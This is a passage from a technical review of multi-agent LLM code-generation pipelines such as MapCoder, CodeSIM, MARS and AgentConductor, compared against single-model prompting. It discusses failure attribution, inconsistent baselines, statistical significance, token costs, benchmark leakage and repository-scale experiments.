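- **The later agent sees only the message.** MapCoder's coding agent also sees the problem statement, so only the planning agent's unwritten reasoning is gone for good.
- **Both agents make perfect use of what they see.** Real models overlook things in long or confusing prompts. If the single agent in effect works from a damaged version of C, the inequality no longer guarantees that it does at least as well as an agent with a clean message.
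- **Both sides get the same amount of thinking.** The inequality concerns information and ignores the work of using it. A well-written contest problem already settles which outputs are correct, so C leaves no uncertainty about them. The difficulty is deriving a program. A plan adds no information to the statement, but it can help because it does part of that work.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, study agents that allocate resources, such as appointment slots. They write the chance of failure as V(H) + e(H), where H is everything the deciding agent has received, V(H) is the lowest failure rate achievable with H, and e(H) is the extra failure from using H badly. More reasoning or a review of the same reports can lower e(H), but only a new response from a source can lower V. For example, suppose the reports leave four equally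 likely slots, exactly one of which is right. An agent that makes no checks picks the right slot at most 25% of the time, however long it reasons. With two checks, it can reach 75%.

Running a program on a sample test is a check of this kind. Because the log comes from the interpreter, the inequality between C and M does not limit an agent that reads both M and the log. If the coding agent picks the wrong meaning of "duplicates", a failed sample test gives the debugging agent the bit of information that the plan left out.

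In practice, models learn something new from the test log because they often make mistakes when tracing a program without running it, even though an ideal reader could work out the result from the problem statement and the code. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect more from a debugging agent with real test results than from a planning agent or a reviewer that only rereads text.

Tran and Kiela tested their argument on multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. They gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same cap on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The table averages results from four 2025 models over two sets of questions. In the chain design, a planner divides the question, workers solve the parts in order and another agent combines the results. In the debate design, two agents answer and criticise each other.

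| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens the models hardly reasoned. From 1,000 tokens up, the chain, which most resembles MapCoder, stayed three to four points behind the single agent. Debate had nearly matched the single agent by 5,000 tokens, so the gap depends on how the work is divided.

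Dropped messages explain only some of the chain's deficit. On 1,175 of the questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, there were 124 that the single agent got right and the chain got wrong, and 72 where the reverse was true. In 23 of those 124, the chain's reasoning included the right answer but its final reply left it out. In the other 101, the chain never mentioned the right answer, so the error occurred during the search.

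Tran and Kiela also replaced some of the tokens the agents read with random ones. The single agent was still ahead with 30% of the tokens replaced, but the chain did clearly better with 70% replaced. The chain never came out ahead when they added irrelevant sentences instead, which are closer to what a pipeline's prompts might contain.

The agents in these experiments answered text questions without tools. They wrote no code and had no test results to learn from, so a coding pipeline might do better or worse. The equal budgets were upper limits, and the single agent used far fewer thinking tokens than the multi-agent designs.

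### Blaming one agent

To apply the stage model to a real pipeline, someone has to assign each failure to a stage. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, provide a general vocabulary for this. From a close reading of 150 traces (records of complete runs), they derived 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. They then used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. These labels describe what went wrong in a run, but not how many runs would have succeeded if one agent had done better.

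A second line of work tries to identify which agent and which step caused a failure. The main benchmark, Who&When, has 184 logs of failed runs, 126 from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built system, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026). The tasks are general, such as web research, and the logs record only what the agents wrote. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that in at least 21% of the cases, the logs held too little information to assign blame reliably. They built a benchmark of 220 failed runs that also records every agent's input.

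Even with complete records, the best method that only reads the trace named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3%. Hiding the inputs and the system description cut these figures to about 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step, to see whether a change there altered the outcome, raised accuracy only from 65.9% to 66.7% for the agent and from 30.3% to 33.3% for the step. People find the task hard too. Before discussing the cases, annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

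Assigning responsibility for a failure is difficult partly because "responsible" has no single meaning. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) attributes a failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, so that a failed test at the end doesn't hide an earlier mistake. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they hold that agent responsible.

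In the fractions problem, if the coding agent skips the reduction to lowest terms and the debugging agent misses the error, the earliest-failure rule attributes the failure to the coding agent, while the rule used by Chen and colleagues attributes it to the debugging agent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible causes and that a benchmark should accept more than one. The share of failures that Lyu and colleagues assign to the planner-coder gap also depends on the attribution rule.

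*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and that judge models identified different causes for a failure when given the same final answer and the same correct answer.

A more direct method is to change one agent's output and run the rest again. *AgenTracer* (2025) uses this to create training data for an 8-billion-parameter model that locates faults, both by replaying failed runs with a correction and by planting errors in successful ones. The supervisor in MapCoder-Lite's data pipeline works similarly, but if the code passes after its correction, that is only weak evidence that it blamed the right agent. The second attempt might have succeeded without the feedback, and a better program can make up for a poor plan.

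## Pass rates of pipelines compared with a single model

To decide whether to use a pipeline, a designer needs to know how many more problems it solves than the same model does from a single prompt. The table lists such comparisons, starting with the easiest benchmark. Within each benchmark, the model that did worst alone comes first. Islam and colleagues measured GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT), GPT-4 and GPT-4o for their MapCoder and CodeSIM papers; these are older models. Lee and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, and Mikhailov and colleagues produced the remaining rows in August 2026.

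| Benchmark | Model | Direct prompting | MapCoder | CodeSIM | Other pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-3.5 | 71.3% | 80.5% | 86.0% | – |
| HumanEval | GPT-4 | 80.1% | 93.9% | 94.5% | – |
| HumanEval | GPT-4o | 90.2% | 90.2% | 95.1% | – |
| xCodeEval | GPT-3.5 | 17.9% | 27.4% | 27.4% | – |
| xCodeEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 18.9% | 13.2% | – | MapCoder-Lite 28.3% |
| xCodeEval | GPT-4 | 32.1% | 45.3% | – | – |
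| CodeContests | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2% | 6.1% | – | MapCoder-Lite 13.3% |
| CodeContests | GPT-3.5 | 5.5% | 12.7% | 16.4% | – |
| CodeContests | GPT-4 | 12.1% | 28.5% | 29.1% | – |
| CodeContests | GPT-5.4-mini | 14.9% | – | – | MARS 50.3% |
| CodeContests | Qwen3.5-27B | 19.2% | – | – | MARS 29.7% |
| CodeContests | Gemma 4 | 48.0% | – | 73.1% | MARS 62.4% |
| CodeContests | Gemma 4, in Python | 48.5% | – | – | MARS 62.2%, PairCoder 70.5% |

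The pipelines had higher pass rates than direct prompting in almost every row. Untuned MapCoder did worse than direct prompting with Qwen2.5-7B on xCodeEval, where many of its runs failed because of formatting errors, and it did not improve GPT-4o's pass rate on HumanEval.

A pipeline should help most on problems that the model solves in some attempts but not most. If a pipeline were equivalent to five independent attempts with a reliable way to recognise a correct program, the success rate compared with a single attempt would rise from 2% to 10% on a very hard problem, from 30% to 83% on a moderately hard one, and from 95% to nearly 100% on an easy one.

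MapCoder raised GPT-3.5's pass rate on CodeContests by 7 points and that of the stronger GPT-4 by 16. On xCodeEval, Islam and colleagues found only limited gains on problems with difficulty ratings above 1,000. With Gemma 4, most of the gain came from hard problems. Mikhailov and colleagues sorted the CodeContests problems into 56 easy, 39 medium and 70 hard ones. MARS solved 40% of the hard problems, compared with 18% for direct prompting. This difference accounts for about 15 of the 24 additional problems that MARS solved overall.

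The 35-point gain with GPT-5.4-mini needs more caution. Direct prompting used about 1,200 tokens and 3.4 seconds per problem, which leaves almost no room for reasoning, and the model solved only about five more problems than GPT-4 had in 2024. The gain is therefore over a model that answers almost immediately, and it could be much smaller if the model reasoned at length first. The Gemma 4 runs have a milder version of this problem, because each reply was limited to 4,096 tokens and a pipeline gets that allowance again on every call.

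### Inconsistent baselines

A pipeline's reported gain depends as much on the single model's direct score as on the pipeline's own score. For GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, the MapCoder paper reports a direct score of 48.1%, while the CodeSIM paper, by the same three authors, reports 71.3% for the same version of the model. MapCoder's 80.5% is a gain of 32 points over the lower score, which its paper presents as a 67.3% improvement, but a gain of 9 points, or 13%, over the higher one. On MBPP, the direct score rose from 49.8% to 75.8% between the two papers, which reduces MapCoder's gain from 28.5 points to 2.5.

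The MapCoder paper gives direct prompting 48.1% on HumanEval but 66.5% on EvalPlus. EvalPlus adds tests to the HumanEval problems, so the same programs can't score higher on it, and the 48.1% must describe different programs from the rest of its row. According to the caption, some of the table's figures come from the earlier self-planning and Reflexion papers. Islam and colleagues probably took the 48.1% from one of them, and it may describe a different model.

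The CodeSIM paper reports three different HumanEval scores for Reflexion with GPT-4o: 87.2% in the main comparison, 91.0% in an analysis of the tracing step, and 88.0% in the test with the LDB debugger. The 91.0% is identical to Reflexion's score with GPT-4, so it may be a copying error. CodeSIM's lead over Reflexion is 7.9 points if the right figure is 87.2% and 4.1 points if it is 91.0%.

A rerun of GPT-4o casts doubt on CodeSIM's main result on HumanEval. In *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested the same version of GPT-4o on the same 164 Python problems, using greedy decoding. Direct prompting solved 156 problems, where Islam and colleagues had measured 148. CodeSIM solved 156 in both studies, while MapCoder rose from 148 to 153 in the rerun, three fewer than direct prompting. CodeSIM's apparent gain of eight problems is therefore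 no larger than the difference between the two measurements of direct prompting.

### How large a difference has to be

Even with a consistent baseline, chance can substantially affect pass rates on small benchmarks. MapCoder solved 47 of 165 CodeContests problems (28.5%) with GPT-4. The standard error is √(0.285 × 0.715 / 165), or 3.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 35%.

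When two methods attempt the same problems, only the problems that exactly one of them solves help show which is better. If there are n such problems and the methods are equally good, each method is equally likely to be the one that solved any given problem, so the difference in the number solved has a standard deviation of √n. If the methods disagree on a fifth of the problems, a difference is statistically significant at the 5% level only if it reaches about 1.96 × √33, or 11 problems (7 points), on the 165 CodeContests problems, and about 9 problems (8.5 points) on the 106 xCodeEval problems.

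With GPT-4 on CodeContests, MapCoder solved 27 more problems than direct prompting, well above this threshold. With Gemma 4, the gains of 24 problems for MARS and 41 for CodeSIM also exceed it. CodeSIM's advantage over MapCoder is too small to pass the threshold. On CodeContests, it solved one more problem with GPT-4 and six more with GPT-3.5, and on APPS with GPT-4 the two tied at 33 of 150. Qwen2.5-7B solved six fewer problems on xCodeEval with MapCoder than without it, which could also be due to chance.

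Some results apparently come from only part of a benchmark. The MapCoder paper reports that Mistral-7B scored 27.3% on HumanEval with direct prompting and 57.6% with the pipeline. Neither score is possible on the full set of 164 problems, but all five figures in that comparison are possible on a sample of 33. On that sample, direct prompting would have solved 9 problems and the pipeline 19.

Scores also vary between runs of the same pipeline. MARS scored 50.3% with GPT-5.4-mini, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points (about seven problems) over three runs.

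### What the extra problems cost

Mikhailov and colleagues recorded the average calls, tokens and time per CodeContests problem for Gemma 4. The ± figures are standard deviations across problems.

| Method | Calls | Tokens (thousands) | Seconds | Solved, of 165 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 1 | 1.8 ± 1.2 | 35 ± 50 | 79 |
| Several specialists, answers merged | 17.6 ± 0.8 | 29.8 ± 5.1 | 361 ± 173 | 93 |
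| MARS without test feedback | 17.1 ± 1.7 | 34.1 ± 10.2 | 192 ± 92 | 91 |
| MARS | 16.6 ± 1.3 | 40.3 ± 8.1 | 244 ± 154 | 103 |
| PairCoder, in Python | 7.6 ± 5.4 | 27.6 ± 20.9 | 427 ± 452 | 116 |
| CodeSIM | 10.2 ± 14.5 | 32.2 ± 54.8 | 818 ± 1,359 | 121 |

Mikhailov and colleagues emphasise that MARS ran 3.3 times faster than CodeSIM. But CodeSIM made fewer calls and used a fifth fewer tokens, so it would be cheaper on a hosted model that charges by the token. For each problem solved beyond the direct-prompting total, CodeSIM used about 121,000 additional tokens and MARS used about 267,000. Direct prompting used about 3,700 tokens per solved problem.

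CodeSIM's standard deviations are larger than its averages because it stops as soon as a program passes the sample tests, but can make dozens of repairs on a hard problem. For example, if four problems in five took 4 calls each and the fifth took 35, the average would be 10.2 calls and the standard deviation 12.4, close to the measured values. The hard fifth would then account for about two thirds of all calls. The average is therefore a poor guide to how many calls a single problem will take, which matters to a user who has to meet a deadline or set a spending limit. MARS is more predictable because it assesses its specialists on every problem, including easy ones.

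The older papers show similar multiples in token use. Islam and colleagues report that CodeSIM used about 13,600 tokens per problem across its benchmarks, compared with about 560 for direct prompting. CodeSIM used about 4,100 fewer tokens than MapCoder on average, but on CodeContests with GPT-4 it used more, 41,700 compared with 38,700. With GPT-4o, MapCoder had no gain over direct prompting, yet it averaged nine calls and 6,600 tokens on HumanEval.

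### Roles, attempts and access to tests

A pipeline adds roles, makes more attempts and runs its programs on the sample tests, while direct prompting does none of these. The headline comparisons therefore can't show which of the three produces the gain. A fairer baseline would give the same model the pipeline's token budget, prompt it repeatedly, run each program on the sample tests and submit the first that passes.

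Such a baseline could do well without any roles. Let p be the chance that one program is correct and f the chance that a wrong program passes the samples. If the model keeps trying until a program passes, the submitted program is correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 0.2 and f = 0.2, this comes to 56%, while a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time.

The published comparisons for MapCoder, CodeSIM and MARS leave out this baseline, but the MapCoder paper's pass@5 results, which allow five direct attempts per problem, are a partial substitute. On CodeContests, GPT-3.5 reached 11.2% with five attempts, close to the 12.7% that MapCoder reached with one submission and an average of 23 calls. GPT-4 reached 18.8% with five attempts, solving 11 more problems than with one, while MapCoder solved 27 more.

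Five attempts are still far fewer than MapCoder's budget would allow. With GPT-4, it used 38,700 tokens per problem, enough for about 35 direct prompts. If the score rose by the same amount with each doubling of attempts, 35 attempts would bring it to

12.1 + 6.7 × (ln 35 / ln 5) ≈ 27%

This estimate nearly matches MapCoder's 28.5%, but it extends a trend from only two points. It also favours direct prompting, because pass@5 uses the hidden tests to pick out a correct program. Using sample tests instead would lower the score. A real equal-budget baseline would probably score between 12% and 27%, so MapCoder may have a true advantage, but a much smaller one than the 16 points in the table.

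The Gemma 4 results in the cost table are consistent with this. Using about 17 calls without test feedback solved only 12 to 14 more problems than direct prompting, while CodeSIM and PairCoder, which search longest against the sample tests, gained the most. Replacing the MARS specialists with generalists, as described earlier, made no measurable difference.

Chen and colleagues come closer to providing the missing baseline. Besides rerunning MapCoder and CodeSIM with GPT-4o, they ran PerfCodeGen, in which one model writes a program, repairs it once using a failed test and then tries to make it faster. They tested 12 combinations of benchmark and programming language. EffiBench-X consists of contest problems that require efficient programs, and BigCodeBench tasks involve calls to software libraries.

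| Setting, all with GPT-4o | Direct | PerfCodeGen | MapCoder | CodeSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 95.1% | 97.0% | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| HumanEval, Rust | 69.5% | 71.3% | 66.5% | 79.3% |
| EffiBench-X, Python | 41.7% | 50.6% | 60.4% | 66.4% |
| EffiBench-X, Rust | 41.4% | 43.2% | 54.2% | 63.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 56.6% | 59.0% | 66.1% | 64.7% |
| APPS, 1,000 problems | 48.9% | 49.1% | 55.1% | 52.4% |
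| Average of all 12 settings | 62.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% | 75.6% |

On easy Python tasks, a single repair by the same model (PerfCodeGen) did better than either pipeline. On harder tasks, the pipelines did clearly better, and their average gain over direct prompting was two to three times PerfCodeGen's. Nearly half of PerfCodeGen's gain comes from HumanEval in Java, where the score rose from 59.8% to 84.8%, so GPT-4o was probably repeating some simple mistake there. Because PerfCodeGen makes only one repair, this comparison doesn't show what one model could do with a pipeline's full budget. On the 30 textbook problems in the ExecuGraph study, a plain retry loop did at least as well as the full set of agents.

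Changing the model often helped more than adding agents. In six of the 12 settings, one of the other four models Chen and colleagues tested, given a single prompt, beat both GPT-4o pipelines. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B alone scored 86.0% on EffiBench-X in Python. But the best model varied by benchmark, so a user would have to know in advance which one suits the task.

PerfOrch, Chen and colleagues' own system, builds on this by choosing a model for each stage from measured rankings. It scored highest in all 12 settings, beating the strongest baseline by an average of 8.2 points. But it runs each candidate program on the scoring tests and stops at the first that passes. With five models to write code and up to five repairs of each program, it can test up to 30 programs per problem. The models never see the tests, but the score reported as pass@1 is closer to pass@30.

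### Saturated and leaked benchmarks

If GPT-4o alone solves 156 of the 164 HumanEval problems, a pipeline can solve at most eight more. Pipelines then differ by only a few problems on this benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether one design is better than another.

CodeContests leaves more room for improvement, but its problems have been public since at least 2022, so newer models such as Gemma 4 may have been trained on them and their solutions. Mikhailov and colleagues do not list this among the limitations of their evaluation. Leaked problems could distort the comparison in either direction. If a model has memorised a solution, direct prompting may already produce it, which leaves less for a pipeline to gain. Self-retrieval could also bring out a memorised solution that a direct prompt misses, which would inflate the pipeline's gain.

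Qwen 2.5 72B beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 22 points in Python on EffiBench-X but was slightly behind it on HumanEval. This may be a sign of leakage, with Qwen having seen contest problems during training, or Qwen may be better at this kind of task.

Problems published after a model's training cutoff avoid the issue, and benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench keep adding new ones. In the planning study described earlier, GPT-5.6-Sol gained only about one point on LiveCodeBench by planning first, so an extra planning stage may add little to a strong recent model. The table at the start of this section includes no frontier model from 2026. Its newest entries are the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and the small GPT-5.4-mini.

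### Choosing the number of agents for each problem

Fixed pipelines spend calls on easy problems that a single prompt would solve. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentConductor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model as an orchestrator that assembles a different team for each problem. It works as follows:

1. The orchestrator estimates the problem's difficulty and picks agents from a fixed set of roles.
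2. It writes a plan in YAML, a structured text format, that lists the agents in layers and states whose output each agent reads. Agents in the same layer run in parallel.
3. The agents work through the plan, and the system runs the resulting program.
4. If the program fails, the orchestrator receives the test results and writes a new plan for a second and final turn.

A plan can have at most 4 agents for an easy problem, 7 for a medium one and 10 for a hard one. Wang and colleagues trained the orchestrator first on 4,500 example plans and then by reinforcement learning. The reward is 1.5 for a program that passes, 1.0 for a wrong answer, 0.6 for a program that doesn't compile and −2.0 for a reply with no YAML. Plans with fewer agents and connections also get a higher reward.

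The orchestrator had the same formatting trouble as other small models. Only 15% of its plans for APPS were valid without the example plans, and 56.5% were valid without reinforcement learning. With both, all were valid.

| Method | APPS | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one prompt | 20.3% | 26.3% | 18.6% | 87.6% |
| MapCoder | 40.2% | 37.4% | 36.3% | 96.4% |
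| MetaGPT | 51.3% | 42.8% | 35.6% | 95.8% |
| AgentConductor | 58.8% | 46.3% | 38.8% | 97.5% |

Wang and colleagues claim that AgentConductor leads the second-best method on APPS by 14.6 points, but in their results MetaGPT is only 7.5 points behind. Of the five leads they state, only the one on CodeContests, 1.1 points over FlowReasoner, matches their table. AgentConductor leads MapCoder by 2.5 points on that benchmark, or about four problems if the set has 165.

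The evidence for adapting team size is an ablation in which removing the reward for small teams lowered the APPS score from 58.8% to 52.6%, so smaller teams apparently improved accuracy as well as saving tokens. On APPS, AgentConductor used about 357,000 tokens in total. The lowest total among the seven rivals compared was about 460,000, but that comparison leaves out MapCoder and MetaGPT. The only single-model baseline is again a single prompt, so the results don't show how a simple retry loop would have done.

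### Building whole repositories

Contest problems fit in one program, so there is little work to divide. Dividing the work might help more when building an entire software project. *An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems* (Donato, Hagar-Dent and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 Java projects created in 2025, after GPT-5's training cutoff, to reduce the risk of leakage. The study gave GPT-5 a written specification of each project and compared a single prompt with two role-based pipelines.

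In both pipelines, a planning agent splits the specification into 30 to 54 tasks and assigns them to agents whose roles it chooses. Each agent writes its part of the code and passes a summary to the next. The second pipeline adds a reviewer, which compares the code with the specification and sends back a list of missing features, up to ten times.

| Measure | GPT-5 alone | Roles, no review | Roles with review |
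|---|---|---|---|
| Classes that compile | 31% | 22% | 40% |
| Similarity to the developers' code (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Required behaviours that appear in the code | 61% | 55% | 78% |
| Tokens per project | 38,000–53,000 | 133,000–263,000 | 104,000–197,000 |
| Cost per project | $0.20–0.28 | $0.71–1.40 | $0.56–1.05 |

Without review, code from the pipeline with divided roles compiled less often than code from a single prompt. Even with review, most classes failed to compile, probably because the reviewer only reads the code and never receives compiler errors. This fits the earlier argument that a test log or compiler message gives an agent information it can't get by rereading text.

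None of these measures shows that the software works. The developers' tests can't run on code with different class and method names, so Donato and colleagues measured similarity and had language models judge which behaviours appeared. The similarity score also favours short output, because it matches each generated class to the closest original class and doesn't penalise missing classes. The pipeline with review wrote the least code, about 1% of the original for the most complex projects.

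*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) provides stronger evidence because the study scored finished programs on hidden tests and compared the methods at equal cost. A main agent running in OpenAI's Codex tool either could delegate work to up to 20 subagents or had to work alone. The researchers drew 30 random tasks from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo tasks require writing a Python library from a written description. ProgramBench tasks require building a working copy of an existing program, which the agent can run to compare outputs.

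| Benchmark and model | Score alone | Score with subagents | Cost alone | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Here the score is the average share of hidden tests passed, and the costs for all three models use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The subagents added 1 to 5 points at about three to four times the cost. More than half of the gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from one task, where the score rose from 13.0% to 87.7%. Two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so the gain on any single task is weak evidence of a real improvement.

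At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the team. After spending $3 on an NL2Repo task, GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 67.1% of the tests when working alone and 31.5% when working with subagents. On ProgramBench, the team had passed no tests after spending $3, because its main agent had not yet written the file that joins the modules into a working program.

Subagents helped more on hard ProgramBench tasks, partly because a single agent tended to stop as soon as its own checks passed. Lyu and colleagues tested this on 16 hard tasks by instructing the single agent to explore the original program's behaviour before writing any code. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction raised the average score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%, while subagents raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. The median gains were only 1.3 points with the instruction and 4.9 with subagents, so a few tasks produced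 much of the average benefit.

The instruction barely helped GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-6.1 Sol's average score fell by 1.5 points. The average gain from subagents on these 16 tasks also shrank with newer models, from 8.8 points to 6.0 and then 2.8. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to newer models checking their own work more. The trend is uncertain, though, because the median gain on the ten hard tasks in their random sample rose over the same three models, from 2.0 points to 5.6 and then 8.4.

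Lyu and colleagues also ran three hard tasks for much longer, giving the single agent up to 20 hours. Subagents overtook it late in the run at equal cost on two tasks and did worse on the third. Part of the problem was that the single agent's long conversation led it to keep making small edits to the same code. When they cleared the conversation every three hours and let the agent continue from its existing code, it made faster progress in the first hour in all six comparisons. A new team of subagents did no better than the single agent with a cleared conversation when both started from the same code and spent the same amount.
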